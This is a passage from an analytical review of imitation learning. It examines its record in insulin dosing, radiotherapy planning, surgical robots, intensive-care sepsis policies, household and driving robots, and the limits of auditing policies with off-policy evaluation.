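Defenders of robust methods can reply that ordinary imitation also makes an assumption, which is that conditions won't change. Agrawal and colleagues note that with a radius of zero, their problem reduces to non-robust imitation with the balance equation added. A developer who doesn't choose a radius has in effect chosen zero. That choice is hard to defend if, as Shi and Chi argue, old records often come from a period when conditions were different. If a developer states which set of changes the method allows for, other people can at least dispute that specific set.

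An imperfect uncertainty set can also help. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports simulations in which policies trained with total variation, Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets usually outperformed the non-robust policy, and all of them did when the change was large.

The reply is convincing when the set contains a change that someone can name and measure. The controller of Gahlawat and colleagues comes close, because its certificate depends on a limit on unknown forces that engineers can compare with the machine's surroundings. The reply is much weaker for BE-DROIL. Its published settings omit the radius, and its test robots lay outside any total variation set smaller than the set of all dynamics. The best reason to prefer BE-DROIL to plain cloning is that its simulated robots stayed upright longer.

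## How has imitation performed in medical care?

In medicine, imitation has its best record where the expert was a well-tested computer program, and its weakest in intensive care, where the experts were doctors whose choices nobody had checked. Judging by their published evaluations, none of the systems described here had a formal robustness guarantee like BE-DROIL's. Their developers relied on tests, built-in limits and people who could step in.

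### Insulin doses copied from an algorithm

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can be dangerous within hours. An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump connected by a program that sets the dose. The University of Virginia's program uses model predictive control, which forecasts how glucose will respond to possible doses and picks the best one. This takes a lot of computing for a device as small as a pump, so Boris Kovatchev's team trained a neural network to copy the program.

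*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the trial of this network. The training data came from about 4.5 million simulated days of the original program, or more than 12,000 years of treatment. This setting removes most of the problems imitation has elsewhere. Researchers can record the program's response to any simulated situation, including ones too dangerous to create in a person. The network can also receive all of the program's inputs, so there is no hidden confounder.

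The trial compared the network directly with the program it imitated. According to the UVA School of Medicine, 15 adults took part. All of them already used automated insulin delivery, and each spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each system, in random order.

| | Network | Original program |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
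| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Time to calculate one dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

Both programs also ran in the background on identical inputs, and their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, or about three quarters of a unit a day if every difference had been in the same direction. There were no adverse events. The trial was too small to prove that the network is no worse than the original, and two days in a hotel leave out most of ordinary life. Kovatchev's team wants a separate safety system to supervise such networks, because the networks' decisions are hard to inspect.

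The network made the calculation about six times faster and left glucose control about the same. The developers wanted this result, and a faithful copy would not be expected to do more.

A later pilot study by Pryor and colleagues, which Rodrigues and colleagues also review, tested a similar approach in daily life. Its system, AIDANET, replaced a control program with a network that needs only 11 kilobytes of storage. On past data, 99 per cent of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original program's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Six adults used AIDANET for a week, with remote safety monitoring, and their usual commercial systems for another week. Their average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 with their usual systems. Six people are too few to establish a benefit, and because the study compared AIDANET with different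 products, any benefit could come from the program the network copied.

### Radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy plan sets out how to deliver a high dose to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. The plan is complete before treatment starts, so a clinician can reject a bad one, and copying errors cannot compound. But past plans are a less certain standard than a tested program. Clinicians approved them, yet *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* notes that specialists differ significantly over where the target's boundary lies. The plans from the paper's one-click system fell within the variation between human planners, but this is a loose standard because the range includes the weaker planners as well as the best.

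McIntosh and colleagues tested a model that had learned from past treatment plans for prostate cancer, first in simulation and then in real care. The review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports that clinicians who did not know the source of each plan judged 89 per cent of the model's plans acceptable. They preferred the model's plan to the human one in 72 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47.

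A model can outperform the experts it copies if their mistakes are mostly random, as happened with the chess models that beat the players they imitated. The reviewers may also have simply preferred plans that looked typical. The study measured clinicians' opinions, not whether patients had fewer cancer recurrences or side effects.

When the chosen plan was going to be used on a patient, the treating physicians picked the model's plans 21 per cent less often than in simulation, even though those plans had scored better on numerical measures. According to the review, simulated tests may therefore not predict what doctors will accept when treating a real patient. The physicians may have noticed real flaws that the scores missed, or they may just have become more cautious. Either way, about one plan in nine was unacceptable, so the physicians' choice was a necessary safeguard.

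Evidence from brachytherapy, in which doctors implant small radioactive seeds in or near the prostate, also shows time savings more clearly than better quality. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes a planning system by Nicolae and colleagues that took about 2 minutes per plan, compared with 43 by hand. In a test with 41 patients, its plans needed changes about as often as manual ones did.

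A second system, by Aleef and colleagues, took 3 minutes instead of 20, and 90 per cent of its plans counted as acceptable. However, every acceptable plan needed changes (60 per cent of all plans needed minor ones and 30 per cent needed major ones), so a high acceptance rate can include a lot of correction by hand.

### A robot that clips and cuts

Compounding error is also a problem in surgery. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot to perform one phase of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to find the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, place three clips on each, and cut between the clips. In tests on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which it had seen in training, it completed the phase every time without anyone taking over.

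In an interview for Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), team member Axel Krieger described the robot's training as watching expert surgeons. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the training data, specifies that the demonstrators were two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident. They recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations of 17 short tasks on 34 pig gallbladders. People can learn to place a clip well without being surgeons, but their demonstrations are weak evidence of surgical judgement, such as knowing when to abandon a plan.

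The recording method also left out some difficulties. To use each gallbladder many times, the assistants mostly used non-locking clips and stopped before closing the scissors. The researchers then calculated the closing movement and added it to the data. They also excluded about 10 per cent of the tissues for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct, so the robot had no examples of the cases in which a surgeon would need to take the most care.

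SRT-H uses two policies. The first, a planner, takes recent camera images every three seconds and outputs an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me". The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the assistants deliberately put the robot into bad positions and then demonstrated how to recover. The researchers also refined the planner with a version of DAgger, so the method was not purely offline.

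Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* show the robot aiming a clip at both tubes at once, overshooting a target and failing to grab the gallbladder. Each time, the planner's instructions corrected the mistake. Without such corrections, a 99 per cent success rate on each task would give only an 84 per cent chance of completing all 17.

The robot succeeded eight times in a row, but that does not rule out a failure rate of almost one in three. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, people loaded the clips and changed the tools, and they could have taken over at any time. Researchers compared the robot with only one surgeon. It moved more smoothly than the surgeon but took about 41 per cent longer, partly because the team ran it slowly enough for someone to intervene, Krieger told Science Friday. The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot kept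 working when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but this did not test whether it could stop a bleed.

A robot can also learn the smaller role of assisting a surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose imitation methods on suture following, in which the robot assists while the surgeon stitches, and concluded that robots could feasibly learn such assistance by imitation.

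### Live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. A policy trained to imitate these recordings then controlled two robot arms, whose instruments included one that cuts with electric current, on four other live rabbits.

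The policy removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over control with one of the robot's arms in an awkward position, and a safety program that monitors the joints stopped the robot before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

The surgeon did a substantial part of the work. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position and handed over control, and could take it back at any moment. The policy was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds. During that time the surgeon pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, because the program meant to recognise the phase had failed. On images from the camera used on the live animals, its phase labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6 per cent of the time. An ordinary distribution shift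 had disabled the part of the system that corresponds to SRT-H's planner.

Several fixed limits protected the animals. The cutting current could flow only if five conditions were met, including a closed jaw and an operator's switch. The arms would also stop if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where it entered the body. The shaft never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres under the policy's control, and it exceeded the limit that day only when people were steering the arms.

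Before the live tests, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, running each one 16 times. Their results suggest that a surgical policy should not be chosen by its accuracy on recordings. In one comparison, retraining more layers of the pretrained network that processes the camera images made the policy better at predicting the surgeon's actions, but the policy also pushed an instrument dangerously far out of line more often.

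| Layers retrained | Error on held-out recordings | Runs with a dangerous push | Runs that safely lifted and gripped the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Timing errors were just as hard to detect. The sensor measuring the instrument's depth lagged about a third of a second behind the one measuring its angle. When the researchers left this delay uncorrected, the policy's error on recordings fell from 0.148 to 0.138, but the share of runs in which it lifted the tissue safely fell from 81 to 19 per cent. The recordings used to measure the error contained the same delay, so a policy that had learned the wrong timing scored well.

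Yee and colleagues also argue that a policy for live tissue has to be trained on live tissue. Training first on dead rabbits reduced the error when they used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when they used all of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it relies on the same kind of offline measure that had failed to identify safe designs. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that SRT-H's results on dead tissue will carry over directly to living patients.

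Some other robot operations in the news are not evidence about imitation. *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026) reports on an operation on a pig, but surgeons controlled the robot remotely. Yee and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal, but it used policies trained with rewards in a simulator.

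In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a robot control the camera throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs, and it kept the view steadier than a human assistant did. They studied where surgeons look and wrote the logic of expert assistants into an explicit map from situations to responses. They chose this over direct imitation because they consider it too unstable over a whole operation and too hard for a surgeon to anticipate.

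### Policies from intensive-care records

Intensive care data are plentiful, but nobody has established that the decisions recorded in them were right. Weisenthal points out that imitation is a poor strategy when the medical community does not know how to treat a disease.

These clones have mostly achieved accurate prediction. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) describes behaviour cloning as good at predicting doctors' actions but flawed because it ignores bad outcomes. The paper's method also learns from patients who did badly and uses a model that predicts death, so its results support learning from outcomes rather than imitation alone.

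A more modest use of imitation is to describe current practice in a form that doctors can read and question. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) does this with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions about the patient. The researchers studied rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, using records of 11,482 sepsis patients with up to 24 hours of measurements each. Ordinary clones can score well by repeating the last dose, so one version uses a separate tree to predict whether the doctor will change the treatment. The researchers also built candidate treatment policies from the trees and compared them with reward-trained policies, using estimates from past records.

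For the children on ECMO, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues had to infer the expert's actions from changes in the measurements, so even those actions are uncertain. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review of research on the most widely used intensive-care records, lists the lack of formal safety guarantees as a problem with many imitation methods.

These studies all used stored records, so they cannot show how patients would fare under the policies. A hospital insulin trial by Ying and colleagues, which Rodrigues and colleagues also review, is a possible model for a prospective test. A machine-learning system recommended doses for people with type 2 diabetes, and doctors, who could reject its advice, followed it 98.9 per cent of the time. Over five days, patients spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6 per cent for patients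 whose doses senior specialists had set. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists. The result is not evidence for imitation, because a system can match doctors' results without having learned by copying them.

A similar trial in sepsis would need to be much larger. Glucose sensors measure the effect of insulin within hours, whereas the outcome that matters most in sepsis is survival, which gives one result per patient. A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20 to 18 per cent.

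## How has imitation performed on real robots?

Robots trained on demonstrations can now fold laundry, make coffee and restock shelves, often succeeding more than 90% of the time on tasks they trained for. Their success rates fall when the scene changes, sometimes to almost zero. The strongest systems no longer learn from demonstrations alone.

### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), of which 4 billion belong to the original image-and-text network. Its training objective is approximately

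$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta\big(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $a_{t:t+H}$ is a block of demonstrated actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ is the recent images and joint positions, and $C_t$ is the instruction with any added context. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, applied to blocks of actions. The model learns to turn random numbers step by step into one plausible block, to avoid averaging different ways of doing a task, such as gripping a cup by the handle or by the rim.

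The added context addresses copied faults. People score each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and mark its mistakes, and the model also receives the recording's length. In use, the operator asks for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. When Ai and colleagues added slower and lower-quality laundry demonstrations to the training data, the model with labels kept improving, while one without them could get worse. Like other remedies for copied faults, the labels miss any faults the labellers don't recognise.

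Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. In one hardware test, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of large, heavy arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The researchers admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because such a large dataset may contain related skills they don't know about.

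Ordinary homes are harder. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. They completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Broader data evidently made a large difference, but the robots still failed to complete the task in nearly half of the trials.

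### When something in the scene moves

Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time. In the widely used LIBERO tasks, a simulated arm moves household objects. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven features of these tasks, including the camera's position and the wording of the instruction. According to *DIVA* (2026), the LIBERO-Plus test set contains 10,030 variants, and its official rules allow training only on the standard demonstrations.

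The table gives success rates for two models that Fei and colleagues tested and two later ones. The later results come from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), whose model is called MCF-Proto, and *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Change | π0 (94.2% unchanged) | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% unchanged) | MCF-Proto, May 2026 | ΔWAM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
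| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

The newest model largely copes with unfamiliar starting poses, but it handles new object layouts worse than the older models did. Its reported overall success rate of 87.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the other figures reported for it. With the official mix of variants, those figures would give an overall rate of only about 83 per cent, even with a perfect score on the seventh change, image noise.

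Some of the weakness comes from the equipment. After the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent for a version without one. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its close-up view stays useful.

A robustness guarantee like BE-DROIL's covers only changes in dynamics. It would not cover the camera moves and new starting poses that hurt the 2025 models most, because neither changes the physics.

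High scores on reworded instructions can also mislead. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still reached for the original object. The model had learned which movement went with which scene, much as a driving policy can learn to brake when it sees the brake light.

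*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard scores did not reveal this. The standard test repeats the training tasks with shifts in object position too small to see, so a model can do well by replaying what it memorised. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target, a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle used to be. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. When objects were moved further, models that had scored above 90 per cent fell to almost zero on many tasks. The strongest, π0.5, still scored 38 per cent on one group of tasks.

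These results look much worse than the layout scores in the table because LIBERO-Plus counts both adding distracting objects and moving the target as a new layout. Several models ignored the added objects, while moving the target caused most of the failures. A hospital or factory would need to know the score for moved targets, since people rarely put a tool back in exactly the same place.

Later models appear to follow instructions more closely. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put rubbish in the dish container and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what its training data showed, it did far better than the company's earlier models. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures how far each model's score falls from its own score under unchanged conditions, so a high starting score is less likely to hide a large fall.

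### Blind tests on real robots

On real robots, small differences in setup can favour one policy, and an evaluator who knows which policy is running may unconsciously help it. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to prevent both problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Evaluators ran 1,800 real-world trials without knowing which policy they were testing. They matched the scene to a reference image before each trial, and each policy faced the same starting scenes in random order.

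Researchers tested whether training a robot on many tasks improves its performance on a single one. They trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, refined it separately for each task, and compared it with policies trained on that task alone. Across all tasks combined, the refined model did better under both ordinary and changed conditions. In simulation, it clearly beat the single-task policy on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. For setting a breakfast table, it needed only 15 per cent of the task's demonstrations to beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

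Broad training therefore makes imitation more robust, but success rates on most tasks still fell when conditions changed. The model without task-specific refinement was no better overall than the single-task policies, and on real robots it was sometimes worse, although the team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data. The rates don't show how well such robots would do in ordinary work, because the team set the difficulty of the tasks to aim for about 50 per cent success. Even with 50 trials per task, an observed rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 37 to 63 per cent.

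*RoboArena* (2025) spreads testing across seven universities and research institutes. Evaluators choose their own tasks, run two policies without knowing which is which, and say which did better. More than 600 pairwise test episodes produced a ranking of seven policies. Letting evaluators choose tasks makes the ranking more representative of varied use, but a buyer can't tell from a ranking whether even the best policy is good enough.

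Progress has been very fast in late 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed to control robots. Playground credits the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. These gains are evidence about what robots can do, but they are weak evidence about learning from robot demonstrations, because much of the progress comes from general language models.

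### Practice after the demonstrations

Physical Intelligence began adding practice to its imitation-trained models in 2025. In its method, RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π*0.6*, the robot attempts a task many times while people label each attempt a success or a failure. An operator can also take over to correct a mistake. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If $\hat T_t$ is that prediction at step $t$, the advantage of the next $N$ steps is

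$$A=\hat T_t-\big(N+\hat T_{t+N}\big)$$

Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. The robot has used 10 steps to get 20 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is 10. RECAP labels actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold as positive and the rest as negative. It trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, with each action's label as an input. When the robot is in use, that input is set to positive. This is still imitation, but the labels depend on results.

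RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before practice. The robot succeeded about 90 per cent of the time or more on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, the robot at first often folded a shirt incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time.

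RECAP labels every human correction as positive, on the assumption that the person who takes over is right. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone are enough, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts do it inconsistently.

A comparison on 16 two-armed robots supports that doubt. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four shop-restocking tasks and four longer ones, such as making tea or packing shoes. In their own method, all the robots practise at once and send their results to a shared policy. Scores run from 0 to 1.

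| Training | Restocking | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| With human corrections (HG-DAgger) | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| With RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, with practice | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The average score across all eight tasks rose from 0.76 with demonstrations alone to 0.85 with human corrections and 0.95 with the full method. Corrections nearly solved the restocking tasks but helped much less with the longer tasks, and the tea-making score fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gap between corrections and the full method on long tasks to compounding error, which can be reduced when the policy learns from rewards which early actions lead to success. Their robots needed only four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours in total.

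For the longer tasks, evaluators scored each sub-step separately and gave half a point for a minor flaw or a single retry, so the score of 0.91 does not mean that the robots completed 91 per cent of the tasks. A robot with a 91 per cent chance of completing each step of a six-step task would finish the whole task 57 per cent of the time.

Part of the gain came without new practice. The version that used only stored data scored 0.88 on average, but that data went well beyond good demonstrations. It also included earlier policies' failures and recordings of people deliberately exploring ways of failing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends shared practice to as many as 96 robots, with no additional expert actions.

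The line between imitation and practice is also becoming less clear. π0.7 matched specialist models that had practised with RECAP, without practising on those tasks itself. But it learned partly by imitating recordings of earlier models, some of which had already practised through reinforcement learning. It also did worse when Ai and colleagues left out recordings from the company's robot tests.

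Demonstrations alone can produce a useful robot, but these results suggest that a dependable one must also learn from its own mistakes. Those mistakes are acceptable when a failed attempt means a badly folded shirt. Learning from them also makes testing harder, because each update creates a new policy. *Physical AI* points out that training in rounds, as RECAP does, leaves time for independent checks between updates. Wang and colleagues' robots received a new version of the policy every 50 training steps, so a safety test of one version might provide little evidence about the version in use an hour later.

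### Why Waymo's researchers went beyond imitation

Driving has produced far more demonstrations than any other field of robotics. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo, trained a driving policy on 30 million examples and concluded that these were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex traffic. They then altered the recorded driving to create situations such as collisions and cars leaving the road, and added penalties for these events to the training loss. The resulting policy drove a real car.

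Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, went a step further and let the policy practise in a simulator. Their data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. They trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term adds a simple safety reward $R$, which penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The second term rewards driving like a person, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Imitation guides the policy where human examples are plentiful, and the safety reward guides it in unfamiliar situations.

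The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure means colliding or leaving the road during a segment.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
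| Imitation plus safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than the better imitation method and 55 per cent less often than behaviour cloning. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because dangerous situations are rare in the data and imitation has no explicit penalty for a collision, so a drive that clips a parked car may differ only slightly from human driving.

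The case against pure imitation is weaker in ordinary traffic. Across all segments, imitation with practice had slightly fewer failures than the combined method, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. The combined method also covered less distance.

All of these rates were measured in simulation, not on the road. At 2.81 per cent per ten-second segment, a car would fail about once every six minutes. The simulator replayed the recorded movements of other road users, who could not react if the policy drove differently from the original driver. In 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined policy, one of these replayed road users hit the car.

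Between 2018 and 2022, Waymo's researchers moved from penalising artificial mistakes to letting the policy make its own mistakes in a simulator. Neither paper establishes how much of the software in Waymo's current driverless cars relies on imitation, so the fleet's crash record is not evidence for or against imitation.

### Failed tasks and injured people

A robot's success rate does not measure its safety. Some failures hurt no one, as when the refined model left the robot standing still in 89 of 200 runs of one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks. A robot that folds a shirt on time could still have hit someone with its arm.

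The main results for the robot arms measure success, progress through the task or speed, so they can't show how often the robots would injure people. RECAP's reward favours finishing quickly and has no separate term for contact with a person. Its raters could mark a dangerous run as a failure, but only if they had been told to look for danger. The driving study came closer to measuring harm because it counted simulated collisions. Kelly and colleagues' road test counted collisions with simulated obstacles, and the DexDICE tests measured how often a robot came too close to an obstacle. The surgical study on live rabbits tracked the animals' survival.

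Measuring injuries directly would take far more trials than measuring success. Even if nobody had been hurt in the Toyota team's 1,800 real-world trials, the injury rate could still be about one in 600 tasks. At that rate, a robot that did 100 tasks a day would injure someone about once every six days on average.

Formal robustness guarantees have even less support from real machines. BE-DROIL, DrilDICE, and Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's drone controller were all tested in simulation. DexDICE ran on real hardware, but its proof does not cover changed dynamics. The large robot models get their robustness from broad data and practice, and their developers support it with test results rather than a proved bound.

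## What can an audit before deployment find?

An audit is a planned examination of a policy's data, behaviour and test results before anyone relies on it. It can find many technical faults with little effort. Showing that the policy's decisions are good is much harder, because when the policy disagrees with the expert, the recorded data don't include the result of the policy's choice.

### Checking the demonstrations

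Auditors start by checking where the demonstrations came from and how developers turned them into states and actions. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe a fault that four-hour time steps can cause. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, so a policy could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. An auditor could find this by comparing a sample of steps with the original charts.

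Auditors should also count how often the experts took each action in each kind of situation. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained reinforcement-learning policies on sepsis records and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm learned to recommend minimal treatment despite having almost no data on it for such patients, which a simple count would have shown.

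Repeating the training is another simple check. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and trained a dosing policy, then repeated both steps from four other random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26 per cent of the time. An auditor who had seen only one policy would not have known how much its choices depended on the random starting point.

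None of these checks can find information that nobody recorded, so auditors also have to ask the clinicians what else they relied on.

### Agreement with the expert

Comparing the policy with the expert on held-out records shows whether the policy learned to copy at all, but the score needs a baseline. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured agreement with doctors' doses of two drugs for sepsis on a scale from 0 to 1. A network trained to copy the doctors scored 0.31, and a rule that never gave either drug scored 0.20.

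Checking whether the policy agrees with the expert cannot reveal a fault they share, such as wrongly withholding the higher dose from older patients. To find such a fault, an auditor needs outcomes, a guideline, or a second judge who did not produce the demonstrations.

### Estimating results from old records

An audit can only partly check a policy against patient outcomes, which seem the most direct test, because records contain results only for the treatments that patients received. This is the selective outcomes problem. Suppose a policy would have made the same choices as the doctors for 80 of 100 patients, and 72 of them survived. The policy would have treated the other 20 differently, and 16 of those survived under the doctors' care. The doctors' survival rate is 88 per cent, but the policy's could be anywhere from 72 to 92 per cent because nobody knows how the 20 would have done under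 its treatment.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results by reweighting old records, as Weisenthal's formula does for one decision. For a sequence of $T$ decisions, the ratios multiply:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$, $R_i$ is that patient's result, and $\hat V$ is the estimate. If the policy always recommends a single dose, the ratio is zero whenever the doctor chose a different dose, so one mismatch removes the patient from the calculation.

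If a policy matches the doctor's choice with probability 0.7 at each of 20 steps, it matches the whole sequence with probability $0.7^{20}\approx0.0008$. An audit that uses only records matching the policy at every step would therefore keep about 8 of 10,000. Even if all 8 patients survived, the death rate under the policy could still be as high as 31 per cent.

| Chance of a match at each step | Records left from 10,000 after 20 steps |
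|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 1,216 |
| 0.95 | 3,585 |

The losses in real data are similar. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 counted towards the estimate for their learned policy. Those patients were also untypical, staying for an average of 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for the whole group. For a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

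Evaluating a policy that outputs probabilities discards fewer patients, but a few of them can carry most of the weight in the estimate. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$, measures how evenly the weight is spread. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one of 500 patients carried almost 99 per cent of the weight in the estimate for a random policy, so the effective sample size was about 1.

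A policy that copies the doctors perfectly avoids the loss, because it chooses each action with the same probability as they do, which makes every weight 1. But the estimate is then just the doctors' own average result, so off-policy evaluation works best when it adds least to what their records already show.

Other estimators use a fitted model to predict the missing results, which makes them steadier but adds the model's errors. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that even when estimators agree, auditors still need to check the assumptions those estimators share. Auditors can also ask people to judge what would have happened under treatments that nobody gave. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023), ideal judgements raised the effective sample size to 994 out of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients,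 but real doctors would have to guess at these outcomes.

### The AI Clinician dispute

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the system's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than doctors' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

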